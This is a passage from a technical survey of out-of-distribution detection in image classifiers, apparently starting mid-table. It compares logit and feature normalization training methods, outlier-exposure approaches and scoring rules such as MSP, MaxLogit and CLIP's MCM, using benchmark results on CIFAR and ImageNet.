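| 1 | 24% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 13% |
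| 0.1 | 99.98% | 96% |
| 0.04 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Wei and colleagues argue that a high minimum loss makes training difficult, and small values of τ worked best in their tests. They searched values between 0.001 and 0.05, using random noise as the unfamiliar data, and chose 0.04 for CIFAR-10. The search takes a lot of computation because each value requires training another network.

A very small τ can also make training unstable, because the gradient contains the factor 1/(τ‖z‖), which grows as τ or the logits shrink. Kornblith and colleagues found that training with a related cosine-based loss was unstable for τ below 0.05, and they multiplied the loss by τ to compensate.

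### Results on small images

Wei and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each loss and scored the images by MSP. The table gives FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted, averaged over five training runs.

| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 64.1% | 28.6% | 84.1% | 70.7% |
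| House numbers (SVHN) | 50.3% | 8.0% | 79.1% | 46.0% |
| Scenes (LSUN), cropped | 33.3% | 2.4% | 67.9% | 13.9% |
| Scenes (LSUN), resized | 42.5% | 10.9% | 82.2% | 68.7% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 46.6% | 12.3% | 84.5% | 71.5% |
| Scenes (Places) | 60.2% | 31.6% | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| Mean | 49.52% | 15.65% | 79.82% | 58.49% |

Accuracy hardly changed, going from 94.75% to 94.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.23% to 75.12% on CIFAR-100. Mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 improved similarly with a ResNet-34, falling from about 48% to 16%, and with a DenseNet, another kind of convolutional network, falling from about 50% to 19%.

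The CIFAR-10 gain is large on every test set. On CIFAR-100, two thirds of the gain comes from house numbers and cropped scenes, and there is almost none on the Places photographs. Part of the CIFAR-10 gain is available without retraining, since scoring the ordinary network by L instead of MSP already lowered mean FPR95 to 26.8%.

### Confidence becomes too low

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of whether confidence matches accuracy. It groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one temperature after training, usually reduces ECE.

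| Dataset | Training | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 3.20% | 0.66% |
| | LogitNorm | 66.95% | 0.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 11.69% | 2.18% |
| | LogitNorm | 70.45% | 1.67% |

Almost all of the 66.95% calibration error is underconfidence. The CIFAR-10 network was right about 95% of the time, so its mean confidence must have been roughly 28%. Training used logit vectors of length 25, but the raw vectors for familiar test images have a mean length of only 1.48. By the formula for the confidence ceiling, a ten-class vector of that length cannot give any class a probability above 35%.

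Wei and colleagues show one pair of images that both received a confidence of 1.0 under ordinary training. The LogitNorm network gave the familiar image 0.66 and the unfamiliar one 0.14. These low numbers are good for ranking images, but an application that displays them as probabilities would badly mislead its users.

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a ResNet-18, with an ECE of 58.7% on raw logits. Dividing each image's logits by τ‖z‖, as in training, reduced the ECE to 4.1%. The division also gives every image the same logit norm, so a system that uses it to report confidence should still compute its detection score from the raw logits.

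### Normalizing the norm and penalizing it

A simpler way to stop logits from growing is to add a penalty λ‖z‖ to the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Wei and colleagues tried this with λ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The norms below are means for CIFAR-10 images and house numbers, and FPR95 and AUROC are averages over all six unfamiliar test sets.

| Training | Familiar norm | Unfamiliar norm | Ratio | FPR95 | AUROC |
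|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.2 | 49.5% | 91.6% |
| With norm penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.1 | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.0 | 15.7% | 96.9% |

With LogitNorm, the logit vectors of familiar images are on average three times as long as those of house numbers, although the loss does not depend on length. LogitNorm increased this ratio, but the difference between the two mean lengths fell from 1.89 to 0.99 because all the logit vectors became much shorter.

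This matters for MSP because softmax outputs change strongly with length when logits are small. For example, a ten-class logit vector that points as directly as possible at one class would have an MSP of 35% at the LogitNorm length of 1.48 and 16% at 0.49. At the cross-entropy lengths of 12.80 and 10.91, its MSP would exceed 99.99%.

Short logits alone are not enough to improve detection, though. The penalty also shortened logits, but it did so for familiar and unfamiliar images alike, and detection got worse. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) may show a similar effect. In that study, strong regularization with MixUp and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images, narrowed the range of MaxLogit scores and made the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

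The comparison does not rule out every norm penalty. For a ten-class image whose logit vector points directly at the correct class, a penalty with λ = 0.05 and the cross-entropy loss balance at a norm of about 4.9. The measured mean norm was 1.90, which suggests that training had not reached a good solution. Wei and colleagues report that training sometimes failed when λ was too large. Kornblith and colleagues, who penalized the squared norm on ImageNet, did not have this problem and gained 0.7 points of accuracy.

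A penalty can also help detection if it applies only to unfamiliar examples. *GEODE* (2026) describes a method that creates artificial unfamiliar feature vectors and pushes their length towards zero, which makes their softmax probabilities nearly equal. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC of MSP by 3.8 points for unfamiliar images similar to the training images, but it ruined scores based on the feature norm.

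### Why the ratio widens

Wei and colleagues explain why cross-entropy lengthens logits but leave a rigorous account of LogitNorm's success to future work. LogitNorm stops rewarding longer logits during training, which explains why all the logits are shorter. This does not explain why the ratio between the two norms changed, because dividing both cross-entropy norms by the same number would leave it at 1.2.

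Measurements of the features help to narrow this down. Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023), in *T2FNorm*, repeated the comparison with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Feature norm, familiar | Feature norm, unfamiliar | Logit norm, familiar | Logit norm, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 10.25 | 8.22 |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 1.98 | 0.80 |

The ratio for the features rose from 1.1 to about 2.8, slightly more than the ratio for the logits, so the separation is present in h before the last layer. The class weights also shrank, with the average positive weight falling from 0.107 under cross-entropy to 0.032 under LogitNorm.

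Regmi and colleagues explain why unfamiliar inputs have short feature vectors much as Dietterich and Guyer do, by the absence of familiar patterns. Results from ImageNet suggest that LogitNorm makes features more selective. Kornblith and colleagues found that 92.8% of the last-layer features were active on average after ordinary training, but fewer than 25% after training with normalized logits. They did not test unfamiliar images, so the link to detection is indirect.

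A second possible explanation is that the perpendicular gradient may gradually lengthen the logit vectors of familiar images, while weight decay shortens those of all images. This is an untested analogy with self-supervised networks, where Draganov and colleagues described the lengthening effect.

Ding and colleagues offer a third account, in which LogitNorm encourages features to collapse towards the origin. They first argue that the logit norm is roughly proportional to the feature norm, so dividing by either has a similar effect. Their proof uses a lower bound on the logit norm that fails when a network has more features than classes. For example, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 features and ten classes, so a long feature vector can be perpendicular to all ten weight vectors and produce logits of zero, apart from the bias terms. However, their measurements on real images do show the two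 norms rising together.

Proportional norms do not explain a collapse, because a loss that ignores length does not favour short vectors over long ones. Weight decay seems a more likely cause of the shortening. Ding and colleagues also found that, after LogitNorm training, the features of training images varied mostly along a few directions. That could make the network less sensitive to details that aren't needed to distinguish its known classes.

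### Replications and larger datasets

Independent tests also show the improvement on small images. Regmi and colleagues trained three architectures on each CIFAR dataset, with five runs of each. LogitNorm lowered the mean FPR95 of MSP from 51.9% to 22.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.4% to 67.6% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by 0.01 to 1.17 points.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, includes larger datasets. It divides unfamiliar images into a near group, which is harder to detect, and a far group. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC of MSP.

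| Training images | Near, cross-entropy | Near, LogitNorm | Far, cross-entropy | Far, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 82.7% | 90.1% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 74.6% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

LogitNorm improved detection of the far group on all four datasets, but it improved detection of the near group only on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues' test sets resemble the far group, and four of the six contain scenes, so their averages could not show this weakness on the near group. Zhang and colleagues left out the resized LSUN images because obvious artifacts in those images make detection too easy.

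The full ImageNet result comes from a network trained with cross-entropy and then fine-tuned with LogitNorm for 30 epochs at a low learning rate, rather than trained with LogitNorm from scratch. Longer training with LogitNorm might help or hurt more.

Ding and colleagues break the ImageNet averages down by test set:

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, LogitNorm | FPR95, cross-entropy | FPR95, LogitNorm |
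|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 72.1% | 67.5% | 74.5% | 82.1% |
| NINCO (near) | 80.0% | 81.7% | 56.9% | 55.0% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 88.4% | 94.6% | 43.3% | 20.8% |
| Textures (far) | 82.4% | 89.3% | 60.9% | 40.8% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 84.9% | 90.8% | 50.1% | 32.4% |

The decline in the near group comes entirely from SSB-hard, a set of 980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. Performance on NINCO improved slightly. These results average exactly to the OpenOOD figures, so they add detail but do not count as another replication.

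Work on transfer learning suggests why new classes that resemble the known ones might be harder to detect after LogitNorm training. Kornblith and colleagues trained eight ResNet-50 networks from scratch on ImageNet with each loss they compared. Normalizing the logits raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.8% and made the features of images in the same class more alike in direction. But it lowered the accuracy of new linear classifiers trained on the frozen features, from 60.3% to 45.4% for car models and from 74.6% to 66.3% for types of food. If the features lose details that distinguish two unfamiliar cars, they may also lose those that distinguish an unfamiliar car from a known one.

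On ImageNet, switching the score to MaxLogit gives much of the benefit of LogitNorm without retraining. In the OpenOOD tests, MaxLogit on the ordinary ImageNet network had an AUROC of 89.6% on the far group and 76.5% on the near group. LogitNorm with MSP was two points higher on the far group and almost two points lower on the near group. Retraining has a clearer advantage on CIFAR-10, where LogitNorm with MSP reached 96.7% on the far group and 92.3% on the near group, compared with 91.1% and 87.5% for MaxLogit on the ordinary network.

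Ding and colleagues also report that validation accuracy fluctuated more with LogitNorm than with cross-entropy during 200 epochs of training on ImageNet-200. Final accuracy was 86.4% with LogitNorm and 86.6% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, LogitNorm reduced accuracy more, from 77.5% to 76.1%.

Changes in the appearance of known classes remain a problem for LogitNorm. In another ImageNet-200 test, Ding and colleagues counted corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of those classes as familiar. Compared with cross-entropy, LogitNorm raised the AUROC on the far group from 66.1% to 72.4% but lowered it on the near group from 54.4% to 51.9%, barely above chance.

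More recent work has tried to recover the performance lost on similar classes. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines LogitNorm with a second training method on ImageNet-200. The combination raised AUROC from 82.7% to 83.2% on the near group and from 93.0% to 94.1% on the far group, and restored accuracy to 86.4%, the same as ordinary training. Its near-group AUROC was still 0.1 points below that of MSP on a network trained with plain cross-entropy.

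## Matching the training method to the score

MaxLogit uses long features as a sign of familiarity, whereas LogitNorm removes logit length from the training loss because long logits make the network overconfident. The two are compatible because LogitNorm changes only the training loss. The network still produces logit vectors of different lengths at test time, and a detector can use that difference. Several other training methods also keep length out of the loss and use it in the score, but the best score varies among them.

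### Normalizing features during training

Training can also remove length one step earlier, from the feature vector h. In *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) use two lines of code to divide h by its Euclidean length before it enters the last layer, so the loss depends only on the direction of h. At test time, the score is the length of h before the division.

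T2FNorm, the method of Regmi and colleagues, adds a temperature, τ = 0.1. During training, the last layer receives h / (τ‖h‖), so its input always has length 10. At test time, the system applies the last layer to the normalized features to predict the class, and to the unnormalized features, h/τ, to compute MSP.

Regmi and colleagues also tried normalizing the features at scoring time. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with T2FNorm, this raised the mean FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted, from 19.7% to 48.7%. An ordinary network's mean FPR95 was 53.4%. Both tests used the same trained network, so about 29 of the 34 points by which T2FNorm reduced FPR95 depended on using the features' length at test time.

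Averaged over three architectures, T2FNorm with MSP had an FPR95 of 21.0% on CIFAR-10 and 65.1% on CIFAR-100, which are 1.9 and 2.5 points lower than LogitNorm's. Accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of ordinary training.

Haas and colleagues tested a wider range of training data. The table gives the AUROC of the feature norm, first with ordinary training and then with normalized features.

| Training images | Network | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
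|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 77.8 → 97.4 | 81.0 → 88.7 | 93.7 → 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Compact transformer | 62.2 → 92.0 | 70.9 → 89.7 | 96.4 → 96.4 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 50.5 → 95.6 | 45.7 → 93.6 | 84.7 → 82.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 65.7 → 85.4 | 63.5 → 62.0 | 46.5 → 39.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 68.5 → 85.9 | 66.2 → 64.8 | 52.5 → 49.1 |

The norm became much better at detecting house numbers in every network. But the Tiny ImageNet networks lost accuracy and got slightly worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images, which show everyday objects and are much closer to the training data.

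Haas and colleagues explain the improvement by neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in cross-entropy training. The features of each class gather around a single point, and the class averages become equally long, so length carries little information about individual images. Normalizing the features during training makes them equally long automatically, which leaves the original lengths free to vary. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, familiar photographs, house numbers, scrambled photographs and noise all had features of similar length. After training with normalization, the familiar photographs had much longer features than the rest.

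This explanation is incomplete, because neural collapse describes training images, so it does not imply that images of house numbers should have equally long features. The norm was also somewhat informative in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with an AUROC of 77.8%, and it worked very well in Vaze and colleagues' ordinary network.

Haas and colleagues add that perpendicular updates lengthen h, as in the self-supervised networks of Draganov and colleagues, so images that share common features should end up with the longest vectors. They found that the training images with the longest features had moved the most during training. Part of this result is built into the measurement, because a vector that ends up long must have moved far. Training can also separate familiar from unfamiliar features by length without lengthening them. T2FNorm shortened the features to a mean length of 0.90 for familiar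 ones and 0.15 for unfamiliar ones, but the ratio between the two was 6.0, about twice that of LogitNorm.

The difference in absolute length affects the choice of score. In T2FNorm, familiar features at test time are about as long as the normalized ones the last layer saw in training, so softmax stays in its usual range. In the networks of Haas and colleagues, many features were more than ten times longer than in training, and MSP values clustered near 1. Scaling the features down almost solved this, but the researchers had to tune the scale on test data. MaxLogit needs no such scaling. Over 15 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, its mean AUROC was 96.9% on house numbers and 88.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.4% and 88.7% for the feature norm.

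Other work fits the same pattern. In Zhang and Xiang's networks, the norm was a better signal with a cosine last layer, which also makes the loss independent of the length of h. In *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, Noh, Jeong and Lee (2023) train with a cosine loss and then combine the feature norm with the Mahalanobis distance.

### Dividing by the distance to the decision boundaries

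Ding and colleagues propose extended logit normalization, or ELogitNorm, to correct two problems they found in LogitNorm: features vary along too few directions, and they shrink towards the origin. The new loss divides the logits by the average distance between h and the boundaries of the predicted class. If c is the predicted class, this distance is

D(h) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{k≠c} (z_c − z_k) / ‖w_c − w_k‖.

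Each term is the perpendicular distance from h to the boundary where classes c and k have equal logits. For the cat photograph with logits 5, 3 and −1, the distance is 2/0.71 = 2.83 to the dog boundary and 6/2 = 3 to the truck boundary. Dividing the logits by the average distance, 2.91, gives 1.72, 1.03 and −0.34. Softmax and cross-entropy then work as usual, and softmax gives "cat" a confidence of 61%.

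If the constants b_k are zero, doubling h doubles both the logits and D(h), so the loss does not change. Doubling the class weights doubles the logits without moving the boundaries, which raises the confidence to 79%. The class weights can therefore set the scale of the logits, so ELogitNorm does not need the temperature τ or the repeated training runs that LogitNorm requires to choose it.

Ding and colleagues argue that LogitNorm draws features towards a single point, the origin, where its divisor is zero. ELogitNorm's divisor, D(h), is zero wherever all the logits are equal. In a network with 512 features and ten classes, that is a 503-dimensional region, so the features have more room. This argument has the same weakness as their account of LogitNorm, since ELogitNorm's loss also ignores the length of h. But measurements show that features vary along more directions after ELogitNorm training.

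With MSP as the score, ELogitNorm had a higher AUROC than LogitNorm on the near group of unfamiliar images in all four OpenOOD benchmarks, by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Compared with cross-entropy, it raised near-group AUROC by 4.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on ImageNet, but still lowered it by 0.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on ImageNet-200. Results on the far group were more favourable, with ELogitNorm reaching 93.2% on ImageNet, 1.7 points above LogitNorm.

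ELogitNorm also avoided LogitNorm's loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100. After 200 epochs it reached 77.4%, almost the same as ordinary training.

The benefit also depends on the score. On CIFAR-10, near-group AUROC rose from 82.6% to 92.4% for SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the logits. But on ImageNet-200, it fell from 84.8% to 80.8% for SCALE and from 81.9% to 78.6% for ReAct, which caps unusually large features. These drops contradict the statement in Ding and colleagues' supplement that all six scores they tested improve on both groups.

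A system that displays probabilities from a model trained with ELogitNorm should divide the logits as in training, as it should with LogitNorm. On CIFAR-10, ELogitNorm's expected calibration error was 26.7% with raw logits and 1.8% after division by D(h).

### How training changes the best score

Wei and colleagues compared four scores on Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN combines a temperature with small pixel changes, and GradNorm uses the size of gradients. The figures are mean FPR95 values.

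| Score | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.52% | 15.65% |
| ODIN | 40.32% | 12.95% |
| Energy | 26.82% | 19.14% |
| GradNorm | 58.98% | 17.78% |

Energy was the best score after cross-entropy training and the worst after LogitNorm training. Wei and colleagues did not test MaxLogit, but their energy score is close to it in the LogitNorm networks. At temperature T, the score is

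L_T = T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T),

which lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus T log K. For the LogitNorm network they used T = 0.1, so with ten classes the score is at most 0.23 above MaxLogit. On CIFAR-100 they used T = 0.01, which reduces the maximum difference to 0.05. There, energy had an FPR95 of 65.5% and MSP about 58%. MaxLogit would therefore probably do worse than MSP in the CIFAR-100 network, and very likely in the CIFAR-10 one.

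MSP does well in these networks because their logits are small. Small logits have the same effect as a high temperature, so MSP keeps much of the information about length it loses when logits are large.

The usual energy score, with T = 1, can fail on the same networks. Regmi and colleagues averaged its FPR95 over three architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and got 34.5% for cross-entropy, 55.3% for LogitNorm and 20.1% for T2FNorm. The FPR95 reached 73.9% in the DenseNet trained with LogitNorm.

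A calculation with the mean logit norms that Wei and colleagues measured after LogitNorm training suggests why. The norms were 1.48 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 for house numbers. For ten-class vectors of these lengths that point as directly as possible at one class, the largest logits are 1.40 and 0.46, a difference of 0.94. At T = 1, L is 2.47 for the first and 2.32 for the second, a difference of 0.15. The gap is smaller because the nine other classes contribute most of the sum of exponentials in L. If the house-number image's logits were all 0.15 higher, the energy score could no longer separate the two images. T2FNorm avoids this because its division by τ makes the logits larger.

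Training recipes probably also explain some of the differences between public ImageNet networks. Shijo and colleagues found that MaxLogit had a better FPR95 than both MSP and energy in a Swin transformer, but not in ResNet-50d or MobileNetV3.

### Training with examples of unfamiliar classes

Some methods also train on images of outlier classes, which the system should reject. These classes must differ from the unknown classes used for testing. Van den Bergh and colleagues compared three such methods with ordinary cross-entropy and ARPL, a method that trains only on the known classes.

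Outlier Exposure adds a second term to the cross-entropy loss. For each outlier, the term is

−λ · (1/K) Σ_k log p_k,

with λ = 0.5. It is smallest when all K classes have the same probability. Equal probabilities require equal logits, and a short feature vector is an easy way to get them.

Objectosphere uses a similar term and also acts on the feature norm directly. It penalizes ‖h‖² for outliers and any known image whose ‖h‖² is below a chosen minimum. Both methods train the network to give outliers features with small norms.

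The third method adds an outlier class to the network's K known classes and trains on all K + 1 classes with ordinary cross-entropy. At test time, the scores use only the known classes. An image that strongly resembles the outliers still gets low probabilities for the known classes, because softmax makes all K + 1 probabilities add up to one.

The researchers combined each of the five training methods with MSP, MaxLogit, PostMax, GHOST and OpenMax. OpenMax compares the direction of h with the average for each class and uses the result to estimate the probability that the input belongs to an unknown class.

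On small images, all three kinds of outlier training helped. With four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, cross-entropy with MSP had an area under the OSCR curve of 90.4%. This measure also requires known images to be classified correctly. Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere raised the area to 96.2%, and the extra class raised it to 96.3%. MaxLogit improved the cross-entropy network to 92.5% but made no difference to the Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere networks.

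The results were different on the three ImageNet tests that Bisgin and colleagues had also used. The outliers look quite different from the known classes in the first test and much more similar to them in the other two. The table gives the area under the OSCR curve for ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch.

| Known classes | Training | MSP | OpenMax | MaxLogit | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
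| Dogs | Cross-entropy | 75.6 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| | ARPL | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 77.9 |
| | Extra class | 77.5 | 77.7 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| | Outlier Exposure | 77.4 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| | Objectosphere | 77.7 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| Some hunting dogs | Cross-entropy | 64.9 | 66.3 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| | ARPL | 66.1 | 66.7 | 69.2 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| | Extra class | 68.5 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 72.2 |
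| | Outlier Exposure | 66.9 | 67.1 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| | Objectosphere | 67.8 | 67.9 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Mixed | Cross-entropy | 78.1 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| | ARPL | 78.4 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| | Extra class | 77.8 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 79.7 | 79.6 |
| | Outlier Exposure | 77.7 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| | Objectosphere | 78.1 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 76.9 | 78.3 |

When a network is trained without outliers, the training method and the score contribute almost independently. GHOST, for instance, adds 1.5 points over MSP in the first test for both cross-entropy and ARPL. Once outliers are used in training, the gain from a score depends on the training method. In the hunting-dog test, MaxLogit adds 3.0 points over MSP in the network with an extra class but nothing after Outlier Exposure. In the mixed test, it scores 0.9 points above MSP with the extra class and 0.7 below after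 Outlier Exposure.

Many of the differences in the mixed test are below one point. The researchers averaged the CIFAR results over five trials but list only one result for each ImageNet combination, so the order of close ImageNet results is uncertain. The hunting-dog test gives stronger support for the extra class, which scored 3.1 points higher than cross-entropy when both used GHOST.

Van den Bergh and colleagues report a gain of up to 8.3 points in the mixed test from combining the extra class with a score that uses feature length. This figure appears to refer to operational accuracy, the share of correct decisions at a threshold chosen on validation data. In the network with the extra class, PostMax raised operational accuracy from 70.7% to 79.4%, a gain of 8.7 points rather than 8.3. But cross-entropy with plain MSP already had 78.2%, so the advantage over the ordinary baseline was only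 1.2 points. The starting value of 70.7% seems to reflect a badly placed threshold, since the network's AUROC with MSP was no lower than that of the cross-entropy network.

### Magnitude collapse

The researchers use the term "magnitude collapse" for the failure of Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere. When an outlier looks like a known class, training the network to give the outlier short features also shortens those of the known class. The known images then overlap with the outliers and unknowns near the origin, where the known classes are also harder to tell apart. No later score can restore a distinction that the features no longer contain. MaxLogit can make the result worse because it treats short features as evidence that an image is unfamiliar, even when the image is known.

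The loss must matter as well as the choice of outliers, which was an earlier explanation, because the network with an extra class trained on the same outliers and did not deteriorate in this way. To give an outlier a 99% probability of belonging to the extra class, that class's logit must exceed every other by at least log 99, or about 4.6. A feature vector close to zero cannot produce such a gap unless the class weights are very large, and weight decay keeps them small. Cross-entropy therefore favours reasonably long feature vectors for outliers as well as for known images.

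Van den Bergh and colleagues also measured how the average feature norm of each known class relates to the share of its images that the system accepts and labels correctly. After training with Outlier Exposure or Objectosphere, the norm explained up to 38% of the variation between classes in the mixed test. On CIFAR the figure was as high as 80%, but this is weak evidence because there were only four known classes.

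A test with handwritten characters shows the effect more clearly. The known classes were the ten digits, the outliers were the letters a to m, and the unknowns were n to z. The digit 1 looks like the letters i and l, and 9 looks like g and q. The table gives the share of images accepted and labelled correctly. Each range covers all five scores, and the last row also covers the other eight digits.

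| Digit | Cross-entropy | ARPL | Extra class | Outlier Exposure | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1–97.6% | 86.7–96.9% | 67.0–94.8% | 65.7–86.6% | 58.1–88.7% |
| 9 | 89.5–91.9% | 89.5–92.2% | 92.4–95.6% | 94.2–97.2% | 93.6–95.3% |
| Others | 86.7–97.9% | 83.8–98.0% | 95.2–99.5% | 96.7–99.8% | 97.7–99.6% |

The results for digit 1 fit the explanation, but those for digit 9 fit it less well. The features of the 9s also shrank after training with Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere, yet the system recognised more 9s than after ordinary training. The extra class does not offer complete protection either, since with one of the scores it handled only 67.0% of the 1s correctly. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a handwritten letter l can be identical to a 1.

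The researchers repeated the hunting-dog test with Swin-B, a transformer, to check whether the problem was specific to ResNets. They trained it from scratch for 300 epochs with the AdamW optimizer. Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere again had lower operational accuracy than the cross-entropy baseline, though the drop was smaller when measured by AUROC and the area under the OSCR curve. The extra class combined with MaxLogit, PostMax or GHOST again gave the best results. All the networks did worse than their ResNet-50 counterparts, probably because a large transformer needs more training data. ARPL became unstable with this optimizer, so its Swin-B results are weak evidence of how well it works.

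### Finding mistakes on familiar images

Removing the logit vector's length at test time can help catch a classifier's mistakes on familiar images. For this task, Cattelan and Silva preferred to divide the largest centred logit by a measure of the logits' size. This score improved on MSP in many of the ImageNet classifiers they tested.

The following example, with made-up logits, shows why the same division can help with mistakes and harm the detection of unfamiliar images:

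| Image | Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Largest logit / logit norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 4, −2, −2 | 99.5% | 4 | 0.82 |
| Cat that resembles a dog | 12, 6, −18 | 99.8% | 12 | 0.53 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 | 62% | 0.8 | 0.82 |

The second image is more likely to be misclassified than the clear cat, because a dog is a plausible alternative. Its logit vector is so long that MSP and MaxLogit both fail to rank it below the clear cat, but the normalized score does rank it lower. The third image's logits are the clear cat's divided by 5, so normalization makes these two images indistinguishable, although MSP and MaxLogit both separated them. Mistakes on familiar images depend largely on how the classes compare with one another, but unfamiliar images may differ from familiar ones mainly in the length of the logit vector.

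Label smoothing can make the length of the logit vector misleading. It takes a small share of the correct class's 100% training target and spreads it evenly over all the classes, including the correct one. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing level of 0.1, the target is 90.01% for the correct class and 0.01% for each of the others.

The gradient for a logit is its probability minus its target. Label smoothing therefore adds a downward push of almost 0.1 to the top logit when the top class is correct, but an upward push of only 0.0001 when it is wrong. As a result, the top logits of correct predictions fall, while those of wrong ones hardly change. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It* (Xia et al., 2024) uses this argument to explain why label smoothing makes mistakes harder to detect. It also reports that normalizing the logits after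 training recovers the lost performance.

The feature norm is sometimes useful for this task. Haas and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 test images by feature norm and divided them into 125 groups. In the network trained with normalized features, accuracy rose almost steadily with the norm, so dividing by the norm would discard useful information about mistakes. The relationship was much noisier in the ordinary network.

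Removing feature length after training can sometimes improve the detection of unfamiliar images. *Mahalanobis++* improves the Mahalanobis distance by scaling all features to the same length. That distance assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution, and large differences in length violate this assumption. MaxLogit doesn't make this assumption, so it does not gain from the scaling in the same way.

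The table suggests a first choice for each combination of task and training. That choice should be confirmed on held-out data, since architecture and training settings can change the result.

| Task | Training | Score to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Detect unfamiliar images | Cross-entropy | MaxLogit, if the feature norm is a good signal in that network |
| Detect unfamiliar images | LogitNorm or ELogitNorm | MSP on the raw logits |
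| Detect unfamiliar images | Normalized features, no temperature | Feature norm or MaxLogit, before normalization |
| Detect unfamiliar images | T2FNorm | MSP or energy on the unnormalized features |
| Classify known images and reject unknowns | Outliers unlike the known classes | MaxLogit, with any of the three outlier methods |
| Classify known images and reject unknowns | Outliers similar to the known classes | MaxLogit, PostMax or GHOST, with an extra class |
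| Catch mistakes on familiar images | Cross-entropy | MSP, compared with normalized logits on validation data |
| Catch mistakes on familiar images | Label smoothing | Largest logit divided by the size of the logits |
| Report a probability to users | LogitNorm or ELogitNorm | Softmax after the same division as in training |

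## Maximum-logit scores in vision-language and language models

CLIP, the model that matches images with text, can sort pictures into any list of classes without training on that list. An image encoder turns the picture into a vector v, and a text encoder turns a caption for each class, such as "this is a photo of a cat", into a vector t_k. The logit is the cosine of the angle between the two, divided by a temperature:

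s_k = v·t_k / (‖v‖ ‖t_k‖), z_k = s_k / τ.

CLIP normally uses a temperature of about 0.01, so a cosine of 0.26 becomes a logit of 26. Computing the cosine divides out the feature's length before softmax is applied. MaxLogit is therefore the largest cosine times 100, and it can't benefit from familiar images having longer features.

### Softmax over similarities

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, argue that softmax helps in such a model. Their score, maximum concept matching (MCM), is

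MCM = max_k exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ),

usually with τ = 1, which is about 100 times CLIP's own temperature. The cosines differ by only a few tenths, so the high-temperature approximation holds, and MCM ranks images by how far the best match lies above the average match.

According to Ming and colleagues, an unfamiliar image matches all the captions about equally well, while a familiar one matches one caption clearly better than the rest. The best match alone can be almost the same for both, especially with many classes. The best match is probably also unreliable because nothing makes the caption vectors sum to nearly zero, as ordinary training tends to do for class weights. An image can therefore be unusually close to all the captions at once, an effect that subtracting the mean removes.

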